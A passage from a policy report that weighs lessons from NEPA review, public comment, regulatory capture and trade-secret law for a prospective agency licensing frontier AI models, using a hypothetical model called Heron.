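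The outcome can also depend on which judges hear the case. Adelman and Glicksman studied fifteen years of NEPA litigation and found that judges' political leanings mattered most when the Act's environmental goals conflicted with the president's politics. An official who doesn't know which judges will review an EIS has a reason to write it for the strictest ones.

Defenders of NEPA blame delays on thin staffing, unreliable funding, developers who change their plans and the need for other permits. John Ruple, Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny (2022) examined more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions in *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation* and found that a simpler level of review often did not lead to a faster decision. Common causes of delay included small budgets, staff turnover, late information from applicants and the requirements of other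 laws.

The Center for Progressive Reform likewise concludes that environmental reviews are rarely the main cause of delay. It cites a 2011 Congressional Research Service report that found little data showing that NEPA plays a significant part in delays, but this lack of data is weak support for either side.

It is hard to isolate one cause of delay in energy projects. Joule Post reports that the median power project built between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. The developer may be waiting for the grid connection and the environmental impact statement at the same time, so finishing the statement a year earlier might not make the plant open any sooner.

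Some of the statistics fit both explanations. Ruple and Race found that opponents were less likely to challenge an EIS if the agency had spent longer preparing it. The R Street Institute found that the Forest Service, which has short reviews, was 1.4 times as likely to face litigation as other agencies. But the Forest Service also approves logging, which would attract opponents however long the reviews took. Defenders can say that careful work prevents lawsuits, while critics can say that agencies have learned to protect themselves with years of extra paperwork.

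The high rate of agency victories is just as ambiguous. It could mean that most lawsuits are weak, or that agencies win because they over-prepare. According to Resources for the Future, energy projects that opponents challenged took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others. Lawsuits may account for much of the 15-month gap, but opponents tend to sue over projects that also face local resistance and difficult permits, which could themselves cause delays.

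Litigation risk probably explains more of the delay for the largest disputed projects, while staffing probably explains more of it for ordinary ones. Nobody has good enough data to say how much each contributes.

### Whether review improves projects

The case for tolerating delay is that studies and comments lead to better decisions. One of the clearest examples is the review of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In the late 1990s the Department of Energy published a draft environmental impact statement on the laboratory's operations that did not analyse a large wildfire. After commenters pointed out the omission, the department added an analysis to the final version and began clearing trees and other fuel around vulnerable buildings. In May 2000 a wildfire burned across thousands of acres of laboratory land.

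The Los Alamos commenters predicted a danger, and the department acted on their warning in time. But this is one case, and supporters of NEPA chose it because it went well. In 2014, GAO found little information on the costs or benefits of NEPA reviews. Agencies record when they finish an EIS much more reliably than they record what they changed because of it.

### The reforms of 2023 to 2026

Every administration since the turn of the century has tried to reform NEPA, at first mostly through guidance and studies, according to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026). In 2023 Congress gave agencies two years to complete an environmental impact statement (EIS) and one year to complete an environmental assessment. The same law limited an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, according to speakers in the Federalist Society's *Major Changes to Federal Permitting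 and the National Environmental Policy Act*. Agencies can extend the deadlines after consulting the applicant, and appendices do not count towards the page limits.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered CEQ to propose withdrawing the regulations that had guided every agency's reviews since the 1970s. CEQ withdrew them the next month with an interim final rule. Each agency now relies on its own procedures.

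In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled on the environmental review of an 88-mile railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The D.C. Circuit had rejected the EIS because the federal railway regulator had not fully examined the effects of more drilling at one end of the line and more refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed 8-0, holding that NEPA did not require the regulator to study projects separate in time and place from the railway, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025).

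According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025), Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, summed up the main principle of court review under NEPA as "Deference". He accepted the critics' account of delay and blamed intrusive courts for longer and slower reviews. The Court also said that a defective environmental impact statement does not always require a judge to void the permit, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

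In July 2025, Congress let developers pay for faster reviews. A developer who pays 125% of a review's estimated cost can get an environmental impact statement within a year or an environmental assessment within 180 days. *Big Changes to NEPA This July* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) reports that the original proposal would also have let developers pay to avoid court review. A housing law in July 2026 eased reviews for some projects. In *Environmental Provisions of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, Mandelbaum (2026) saw the law as a sign of "bipartisan antipathy" to NEPA review.

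The largest change came on December 3, 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Opponents now have 150 days to sue over a review, down from as long as six years. They can sue only if they allege direct harm and raised the same issue during the comment period, though the commenting requirement does not apply to comment periods that ended before the law passed. If a court finds a review inadequate, it can only send the review back for correction, and the permit stays in force in the meantime.

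In a memo on the original bill, Bookbinder (2026) thinks the 150-day limit matters less than it seems, since opponents who took part in a review usually sue quickly. Bookbinder objects far more to the limit on remedies, because agencies have every reason to put minimal effort into a review if a bad one cannot stop a project. Sankar (2026) makes the same argument for the environmental law group Earthjustice in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*. Bookbinder concedes, however, that judges had already become reluctant to void permits, because agencies usually reached the same decision after redoing the study.

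C2ES Action (2026), a climate group that supported the bill, is more optimistic. The group concludes in a legal analysis that courts can still generally void a permit for violating other laws, such as the Clean Water Act, and that agencies will want a good NEPA study to defend against those claims. That seems right for a pipeline that crosses rivers, but it is less reassuring for harms that no other statute covers.

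The measured effects so far are modest. The review times CEQ reports had fallen by 2024, but many of the EISs finished that year began before the 2023 deadlines, and CEQ expected further reductions as more reviews benefited from recent reforms. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of decisions and found that lower courts deferred to agencies on nearly every aspect of NEPA, with a handful of exceptions. Yet *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, found that agencies clearly won only 22 of 32 appeals in 2025, lost three and had mixed results in six. That win rate is no better than the 80% the Breakthrough Institute found for earlier years, although the two studies may treat mixed results differently and some of the 2025 rulings came before *Seven County*. The December law is too new to have had any effect.

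### What transfers to AI

The most useful part of NEPA for an AI agency is the way it sorts projects by risk. Sorting models this way would let the agency reserve full study and public comment for those with new dangerous abilities, much as drug law has tiers for changes to an approved medicine. The agency could also borrow the programmatic review, a single study of a whole policy or class of projects. If it studied the hacking risks of all frontier models once, with public comment, and ten of the next twelve releases raised no new questions, only the other two would need a full comment period.

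Sorting can also lead to lawsuits, because opponents can challenge the decision to do a smaller study, as they did in the alfalfa case. An AI agency afraid of losing such a case might give every version of Heron a full review, unless the statute clearly defined what counts as a routine update.

The evidence on staffing also applies to AI reviews. Setting a deadline does not give an agency the staff to meet it, and an understaffed agency can rush the review, ask for more time or keep telling the developer that its application is incomplete. Congress's latest answer is to punish officials. Under the December law, the head of an agency that misses certain deadlines may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency finishes. Paying for more testers seems more promising. Heron's developer could easily afford 125% of the cost of a review, though the agency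 would still have to find experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

The timescale of environmental review does not suit frontier AI models. A dam may stand for a century, so two or three years of study are a small part of its life. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI could replace its leading model five times during a 2.2-year EIS. Even the paid 180-day assessment would take longer than the gap between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2. A challenger who took the full 150 days allowed for filing suit might find the developer about to retire the model.

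Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Measurements of a river taken at the start of an EIS will still be mostly accurate when it is finished, but Heron's test results may be wrong after its next round of training.

The best reason to study a dam before building it is that nobody can easily restore a flooded valley. Heron's developer can restrict or switch off a model that it sells online, so the agency can approve it after a shorter study and monitor it afterward. Open weights are more like the dam because they are hard to recall once released, so a longer review beforehand is easier to justify.

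Builders and AI regulators also need different things from a permit. A company that borrows for thirty years to build a transmission line wants to know that the next administration won't cancel its permit. The December law therefore restricts changes to existing permits that would interfere with a project. Bookbinder fears that this locks in weak permits permanently, but C2ES Action's lawyers read the law's exceptions more broadly, which include actions under "any applicable law or regulation". For Heron, even a mild version of this protection would be dangerous, because the agency may learn of a serious risk only after people start using the model.

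### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers need a record of why each review stopped and started. *Yakym, Panetta Bipartisan Bill to Improve NEPA Transparency Advances in House*, from Rep. Yakym's office, describes a House bill that would make CEQ publish an annual report on NEPA projects and their outcomes. The reports would include preparation costs, staff hours and the date of each milestone, according to Congress Docket's *CEQ annual report on NEPA’s impact on projects*. Agencies should also log every month they spend waiting for the applicant, for another permit or for a vacant post to be filled, and every change they make to a project because of a comment.

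The December law sharply reduced what an agency can lose in court over a bad review, without a matching increase in staff. If fear of lawsuits was the main cause of delay, reviews that begin in 2027 should be shorter and faster than earlier ones, with the largest improvement at the agencies that opponents used to sue most often. Researchers would have to account for the law's new deadlines, which could shorten reviews on their own.

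The 125% fee offers a test of the other explanation, understaffing, because it adds money to a review without changing the legal risk. Developers who pay also get a tighter deadline and may have simpler projects, so comparing them with developers who don't pay would be misleading. Researchers could instead compare agencies that spend the fees on extra reviewers with agencies that don't, since both face the same deadline. If only the agencies with extra reviewers finish on time, an AI agency should worry more about staffing than about public comment.

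## Who comments and whom agencies heed

Hiring more reviewers would not by itself stop an AI agency from siding with the companies it regulates. Supporters of public comment expect openness to prevent such capture, since anyone can read a proposal and object to it. Sceptics reply that companies write most of the comments and know most of the facts, so the procedure may only make their influence look respectable.

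Companies can gain control of a rule by submitting more comments than everyone else, holding technical information the agency needs, or persuading officials before the agency publishes a proposal. A comment period lets others answer a company's arguments, but it comes too late to affect what officials and companies have already settled.

### Who writes the comments

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules and that other commenters did not. Business influence was greater when businesses wrote a larger share of the comments. Businesses wrote more than 57% of the comments in the study and public interest groups only 6%, according to *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011).

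Wagner and colleagues found a wider gap in their study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Each rule covered one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. They chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting gifts and cosy relationships, so any tilt towards industry would more likely come from the procedure than from weak officials. Industry commented on every rule and wrote 81% of the comments, while public interest groups wrote 4% and commented on fewer than half of the rules.

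On average, commenters raised 22 significant issues about each rule, and the EPA made changes in response to 13 of them. 83% of the significant changes weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

Procedure may explain part of that difference. If a final rule contains something the public could not have expected from the proposal, a court may require another round of comment. Deleting a requirement rarely causes this problem, but adding one can. Suppose the AI agency proposes five safety tests. It can usually drop one at a developer's request without taking more comments, but if it adds a sixth at a virologist's request, it may need another round. The agency could avoid this by describing possible extra tests in its proposal and asking for comments on them.

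*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) used far more data to study financial rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The study collected more than 260,000 comments and identified over 6,000 organisations that had lobbied. The data cover more than 800 actions by seven agencies, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and had more success in changing the rules.

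The number of comments can also hide who had the officials' attention. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Kimberly Krawiec read every comment on the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit, and every log of the agencies' meetings about it. Most of the comments came from members of the public who wanted a strict rule, and most of those were copies of a form letter. The agencies, however, met mostly with the financial industry.

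### The problem of proving influence

Suppose the AI agency proposes 30 days of outside testing before a release, Heron's developer asks for 14, and the final rule requires 14. The developer may have persuaded the agency, the staff may have wanted 14 days all along and proposed 30 to have something to concede, or a hospital may have made the same request with better evidence.

The air-pollution study has this difficulty. The EPA's summaries seldom named the industry commenters, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that changes weakening a rule came from industry. They could not reliably separate large changes from small ones, and their coders often disagreed on some measures. The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments, but also with the number of comments from public interest groups, which presumably were not asking for weaker rules. The first correlation could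 reflect industry influence, but both sides probably comment more when a rule is long and contested.

Share prices offer a test that does not depend on reading the rules. *Lobbying with Lawyers* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2018) examined how bank shares moved within the day when the Federal Reserve announced Dodd-Frank rules. Shares in banks that had commented did better than shares in banks that had not, which suggests investors thought the commenters had gained something. This is better evidence than matching texts, though banks may choose to comment on the rules where they expect to win.

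In *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019), Susan Webb Yackee reviewed the research and concluded that businesses often have more influence than others without having captured the process. In one of her studies, which covered 36 Transportation Department rules, businesses influenced some rules but did not dominate. Comments from state and local officials may have helped prevent business dominance by giving the department other information. She cautions that most of the research is observational, so it cannot firmly establish causes.

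*Failure to Capture* goes further and argues that businesses do not come close to controlling federal rulemaking. Its evidence is a 2015 rule on railway tank cars, which the Transportation Department issued after several trains carrying crude oil exploded. The rule required electronic brakes, which the railways strongly opposed. But the department repealed that requirement three years later, so a company that loses during the comment period may still win afterwards.

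The studies give good evidence that comments change rules and that businesses get more of what they want, but much weaker evidence that businesses get whatever they want. A rule on frontier models might draw more balanced comments than a rule on coke ovens, because large companies disagree about it. A developer that sells access to its model online and a chip maker that wants open weights would each have the money and expertise to point out the other's errors. They might still agree to oppose a costly test that would protect the public.

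### Technical information

A company can also win by making a rulemaking too expensive for others to follow. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this information capture. The law requires an agency to consider everything commenters send and doesn't limit how much they send. Companies have a reason to raise every possible technical point, because any the agency fails to answer might help them in court. Groups with less money stop reading, and the agency hears mostly from the companies that can afford to continue.

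Outsiders can have a legal right to comment on a rule but be unable to follow it, even if nobody intends to exclude them. If Heron's developer sends 4,000 pages of test results to be thorough, a parents' group with two employees still can't check them.

The developer also knows things about Heron that the agency cannot easily find out, such as what a safeguard costs to run or what happened in failed training runs. An EPA official said in an interview that the EPA worked closely with industry because otherwise "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". An AI agency would have the same problem with a much newer technology.

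### Before the proposal

Most contact between companies and the EPA took place before the public saw a proposal. For each air-pollution rule, Wagner and colleagues counted an average of 84 informal contacts from industry at this stage, such as meetings, calls and letters. State regulators averaged nine, and public interest groups averaged 0.7. These informal contacts were more than double the number of comments the agency later received.

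Early contact lets a company write the first draft. One corporate official described spending about nine months on a 300-page document that included a complete regulation and supporting data, and giving it to the EPA before the agency had really begun. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact". Early lobbying can also stop a proposal from appearing, which a study of finished rules would miss.

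Public interest groups concentrated on making the EPA act. The agency issued 73% of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, which probably came from lawsuits by those groups. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the deadlines had the perverse effect of making the agency depend even more on companies that could supply the facts quickly. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines would create the same risk for AI, especially in an office with few staff of its own.

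Companies can keep lobbying after a rule is final. The EPA revised about 70% of the 90 air-pollution rules at least once, usually without another comment period. Courts rarely offset the companies' influence because they reviewed only 8% of the rules, according to Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*.

Frontier developers already have this kind of early access. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic promised to provide staff to work with government testers, and OpenAI kept experts in Washington while officials examined GPT-5.6. These contacts probably improved the testing, but they also mean that the officials most likely to draft a safety standard would already know the developers' staff well and may never have met anyone who runs a water utility.

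### Mass, fake and AI-written comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake.

Both sides of the dispute had fake comments. The broadband industry paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. The campaign hired marketing firms to sign people up, for example by offering prizes, but several firms used people's names without permission. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names.

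The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, because the commission's majority had wanted the repeal before the comments arrived. An agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in the comments, and a million copies of a letter contain the same arguments as one. But the fakes damaged the record of public opinion, so an official who wanted to know what people thought could not have found out from the docket.

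Even genuine mass comments are a poor guide to public opinion. *Public Pressure*, a study of comment campaigns, found that most commenters supported the government's drafts under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, because of which groups organised the letters. A related chapter, *Policy Influence*, found that lobbying coalitions did better when they recruited more members of Congress. Legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, while public interest coalitions ran most of the letter campaigns. If the AI agency wanted to know how much risk the public would accept from Heron, it would learn more from a well-designed poll than from a large number of comments.

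Earlier campaigns were easy to spot because the letters looked alike, but AI removes that clue. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, had an early language model write 1,001 comments on an Idaho health insurance proposal. They made up more than half of all the comments, and the people he tested could not tell them from human ones. In June 2025 the air-quality agency for greater Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments against rules to reduce sales of gas heaters, many of them produced through an advocacy platform that uses AI. Staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, and some said they had sent nothing. The agency's board rejected the rules seven to five, though it might have done so without the comments.

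Agencies have mostly prepared for older kinds of abuse. In 2021 ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that they use software to group identical comments and help people whose names were used without permission. The main federal comment website also tries to block bots. These measures don't help much when a real person has a language model write her comment and submits it under her own name, and there is no good reason to stop her.

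Current models can also write technical objections with data and citations, which an agency can't set aside as it can a form letter. A company that wanted to delay a safety test could submit 500 different objections at almost no cost, and the staff would have to check each one to find the few that were sound. Anyone with an AI subscription could then practice information capture.

The same tools could help people with little money. The manager of a small water utility could ask a model to find the pages of a proposal that affect her and help her explain the problem in terms an engineer would take seriously. Agencies can also use AI to sort comments. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites a recent air-quality standard for which the EPA had to process 700,000 comments and took three years to change one number. He thinks courts and the public could also use AI to question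 such large records. An agency would need to publish how its software sorted the comments and have people check a sample of those it set aside. Otherwise, a software mistake could lead the agency to overlook a whole group of commenters.

### Three consultations on AI

Governments have already asked the public about frontier models several times. In February 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA asked whether the government should restrict open weights and gave the public 30 days to comment. President Biden had ordered the consultation and a report, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024). The agency received more than 300 comments from AI companies, universities, advocacy groups and individuals. That July it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks.

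Supporters of open models got most of what they asked for. But the agency's notice had already described the benefits of open models at length, including cheaper access for small businesses and easier research. The agency may have been leaning toward their position before anyone commented.

The Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 comments by mid-March. Many individuals objected to companies training models on copyrighted work without permission. The plan, published in July, did not mention copyright. It supported open models, faster permits for data centres and pressure on states with strict AI laws, all of which large AI companies had requested.

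The leaders of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that the plan was "written by Big Tech interests". More than 90 organisations launched a rival plan, according to the institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*. The president had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office and plainly wanted less regulation, so the overlap does not prove that those interests wrote the plan. The episode still shows the limits of inviting comments without any duty to answer them, since the White House never had to explain why it passed over the subject that so many people had raised.

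The European Union ran a more elaborate process for its code of practice, which tells developers of general-purpose models how they can comply with the AI Act. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations took part, including developers, academics, advocacy groups and national officials. Independent experts chaired the working groups and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, taking comments after each one. The final version followed in July.

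Because the drafts were public, outsiders could see what changed between them. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they could consider, and civil society groups protested. The final code restored some attention to fundamental rights but kept a short list of risks that all these developers must assess, covering weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

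Participation was still unequal. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants often had to vote for questions in an online tool. The developers had a fair claim to extra meetings because they would have to implement the code. But without notes of those meetings, outsiders could not tell whether the chairs moved discrimination because of a developer's argument, a legal concern or their own judgement.

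### The closed review of 2026

Officials showed the White House framework for testing frontier models only to selected companies and released no public draft. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller companies and open-source developers were generally left out of the conversations.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. They accepted that he might need to withhold parts of it for security, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and strengthen those companies' hold on the market. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, so support for publication extended beyond people who want more regulation.

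*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that the framework exempts open models. This complicates the charge, because open-source developers may have missed a meeting about rules that would not apply to them. Their allies had also made the case for open models in a public letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, on July 24, less than two weeks before officials presented the framework.

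The companies with access may have had less influence than that access suggests, and some companies without it may have had more. Nobody can check this, because there is no earlier draft to compare with the final text and no public list of what each company requested. In an ordinary rulemaking, the exemption for open models would have appeared in a proposal. Heron's developer could have called it unfair, a biologist could have called it dangerous, and the agency would have had to respond to both objections.

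An open process may be as captured as a closed one, but it leaves far more evidence of capture, and that is the best argument for open procedure in this area. The air-pollution studies exist because the EPA kept a record, and Wagner and colleagues could show how lopsided the process was only by counting entries in that record.

### Possible remedies

**A funded public advocate.** Wagner suggests appointing advocates for interests that would otherwise go unrepresented. California's utilities commission already does something similar for electricity prices by making companies reimburse groups that contribute substantially to a decision. For AI, Congress could fund a small office through a fee on frontier developers. Ten experts at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, slightly less than the broadband industry spent on its comment campaign. The advocate would need to see unredacted test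 results and join the discussions before the proposal, because most of the decisions would be made before the comment period.

Deciding what the advocate should argue would be harder. The public includes parents who fear Heron and patients who hope it will help find a treatment. Two advocates, one for safety and one for people who would benefit from faster release, might represent the public better than a single office.

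**Disclosure of contacts.** The law generally doesn't require agencies to record meetings held before they propose a rule. In many proceedings, the Federal Communications Commission requires outsiders who lobby its staff to file a summary, usually within two business days. An AI agency could require the same from the day it starts work on a rule, with dangerous details left out. Disclosure takes little work and lets other people see whom they need to answer, but it doesn't give them equal time with officials. The agencies writing the Volcker rule published their meetings, and most were still with banks.

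**Independent technical staff.** An agency that can run its own tests has less need to accept a developer's account of what is feasible. This would probably help more than the other two remedies, because early meetings are so valuable as a result of companies' control over information. But people who can test Heron can earn far more working for its developer, and an official who hopes to work there later may be reluctant to antagonize the company.

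Protecting those experts from politicians has become harder too. Caputo describes how the Supreme Court, in June 2026, ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The administration has also made some career officials easier to fire. Even technical staff who are independent of the companies might have to please a White House that the companies lobby. Congress could spread that risk by paying universities and national laboratories to repeat the most important tests.

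### Measuring capture in AI rules

Researchers could learn much more from AI rules than from older rules if the agency kept better records. Before meeting any company, the staff would write down the tests they thought necessary, seal a dated copy, and then log every contact. After the rule was final, researchers could compare the sealed draft, the published proposal and the final text. If most of the changes that companies wanted were already in the proposal, a longer comment period would do little good, and Congress should concentrate on early disclosure.

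An experiment could test the public advocate's effect. Suppose the agency planned to write 20 safety standards and assigned an advocate to 10 of them at random. If industry got 50% of the changes in those 10 standards and 80% in the others, the advocate would clearly be affecting the result. Twenty standards would be too few to detect a small effect.

Neither comparison would show whether the companies deserved to win. A developer who persuades an agency to drop a useless test has improved the rule. To find out whether the dropped tests were useless, government testers could run them on models after release. If they found nothing important over two or three years, the companies were probably right. If they repeatedly found dangerous abilities that the remaining tests had missed, and the agency had dropped the tests that revealed them more often after private meetings than after public argument,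 that would be strong evidence that open procedure reduces capture.

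## Trade secrets and dangerous technical details

People can argue usefully about a safety test only if they can see how it went. But publishing the file on Heron would give competitors the developer's training methods and give criminals the prompts that make the model write attack code.

When a trade secret gets out, the developer loses money, but a court can estimate the loss and order someone to pay it. The secret would lose value anyway as competitors catch up. Leaked instructions for an attack lead to other people getting hurt, which compensation doesn't undo. They can also stay dangerous for much longer than a trade secret stays valuable. Although a flaw in a water plant's software is useless to attackers once every utility has repaired it, a recipe for a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades.

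Trade secrets and dangerous technical details should also be shown to different people. A competitor's outside lawyer could safely read about Heron's training costs under a court order, but has no reason to see the pathogen recipe. A few details belong to both categories, such as the full description of a filter that blocks harmful requests. The filter is expensive to build, and the description would help people get around it.

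### What agencies must disclose

In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged a federal limit on dust from new plants. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on tests at existing plants, but did not explain how it ran them until after it had issued the rule. The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back because an agency may not base a rule on critical data that only the agency has seen.

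The same court applied this principle to redactions in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008). The Federal Communications Commission had let companies send internet signals over power lines, and amateur radio operators feared interference. The commission released the staff studies it had relied on, but blacked out parts it described as internal opinion. The court held that an agency cannot rely on the helpful parts of a study and hide the rest. The commission then released the missing material, took comments on it, and in 2011 kept its rule largely unchanged.

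These cases interpret section 553, so they would apply to a general safety standard but not to a licence for Heron. They also may not last. Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote separately in the radio case that the disclosure requirement has no basis in the text of the APA. He is now on the Supreme Court, which could well agree with him, given its ruling in *Perez* against procedures that judges add to the APA. If Congress wants the public to see the evidence on Heron, it should require disclosure in the AI statute.

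### What the law protects

Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from someone else. Most courts used to require proof that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for the amount each shop received from the food stamp programme. Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

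Heron's developer could meet that test for most of what it submits. The June 2026 executive order already comes close to promising confidentiality. It directs officials to use confidentiality and intellectual-property protections for the models they review, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*.

However, the exemption generally does not cover information the government produces itself. If the agency's own testers measure how often Heron writes attack code, the developer has a much weaker case for keeping the figure secret. An agency that wants an open record therefore has another reason to run its own tests.

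Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold business secrets, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose them without legal authority. The penalty is dismissal and up to a year in prison. Under *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), a company can also sue to stop the release. An official deciding whether to publish a paragraph about Heron's training has a personal reason to leave it out, because the Act does not punish excessive redaction. Congress can remove the threat by listing the parts of a safety report that the agency must publish, because the Act allows disclosures that another law authorises.

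Publication can also cost the government money. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to get its pesticides approved. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed the confidentiality of such data, so publishing data from those years could be a taking. From late 1978, the statute allowed the agency to publish safety data, and the Court held that a company that applied anyway had accepted those terms. Even for the protected years, Monsanto could not stop the release and could only claim money afterwards.

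An AI statute could follow the later version of the pesticide statute by stating in advance what the agency will publish. A developer's best argument against disclosure would rest on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the Supreme Court said that selling raisins is not a special government benefit for which growers must give up property. The Court distinguished Monsanto's case because it involved a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. A model that can help design a pathogen seems closer to those chemicals than to raisins, but a developer with a safer model could rely on *Horne* with some force.

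### xAI's challenge to California

xAI has tried the compensation argument against California's AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued three days before that date. In a motion quoted by Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models. It also argued that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

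Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls the law modest on its face. But the law also covers systems released before it passed, as Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator* points out. The developers of those systems had no warning, so they can compare themselves to Monsanto in the years when the statute promised it secrecy. The comparison is imperfect because California never promised them secrecy.

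In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's lawsuit proceeded. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI had the right to sue because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but its property claim was too abstract. The judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), but complained that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without going to court, which did not help xAI's case.

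xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in support of transparency, arguing that large developers control what the public can learn about their systems. The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

The March ruling encourages supporters of disclosure, but a law about safety reports would require much more than a summary of training data. A developer that could identify a particular method, its cost and the competitors who lack it would have a stronger case than xAI did. The California summaries also show that a disclosure that is easy to make can tell people little. Popular AI explains that an illustrator may learn which sources a developer used and when it collected them. But AB 2013 does not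 expressly require a searchable list of works, so she may still not find out whether the developer used her drawings.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The main dispute over AI secrecy in 2026 has had little to do with trade secrets. On August 7, more than three weeks before it sued, Protect Democracy requested the White House framework and asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies find and fix software flaws. The National Cyber Director's office, one of the four it wrote to, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

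In the lawsuit, Protect Democracy asked for the records by the end of September. It argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the executive order classifies only the method for deciding which models the framework covers, not the framework itself. Officials had also shown the text to companies. An unnamed White House official had said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The group said it could not wait for an ordinary ruling because new models were already going through the review and California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones.

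Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

The two sides reached an agreement in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But the government's letter of October 30 withheld everything. Bot Mutiny describes the index that came with the letter, which gives the legal grounds for each record:

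| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | National security, another statute, internal deliberation and related privileges |
| Draft executive order of May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and related privileges |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners | 46 | National security, another statute, confidential business information |

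Business secrecy justifies withholding only the messages. The government has a good security reason to keep the partners' names private, apart from protecting customer lists. A hostile state that knew which organisations had early access to a powerful model would know whose computers to break into.

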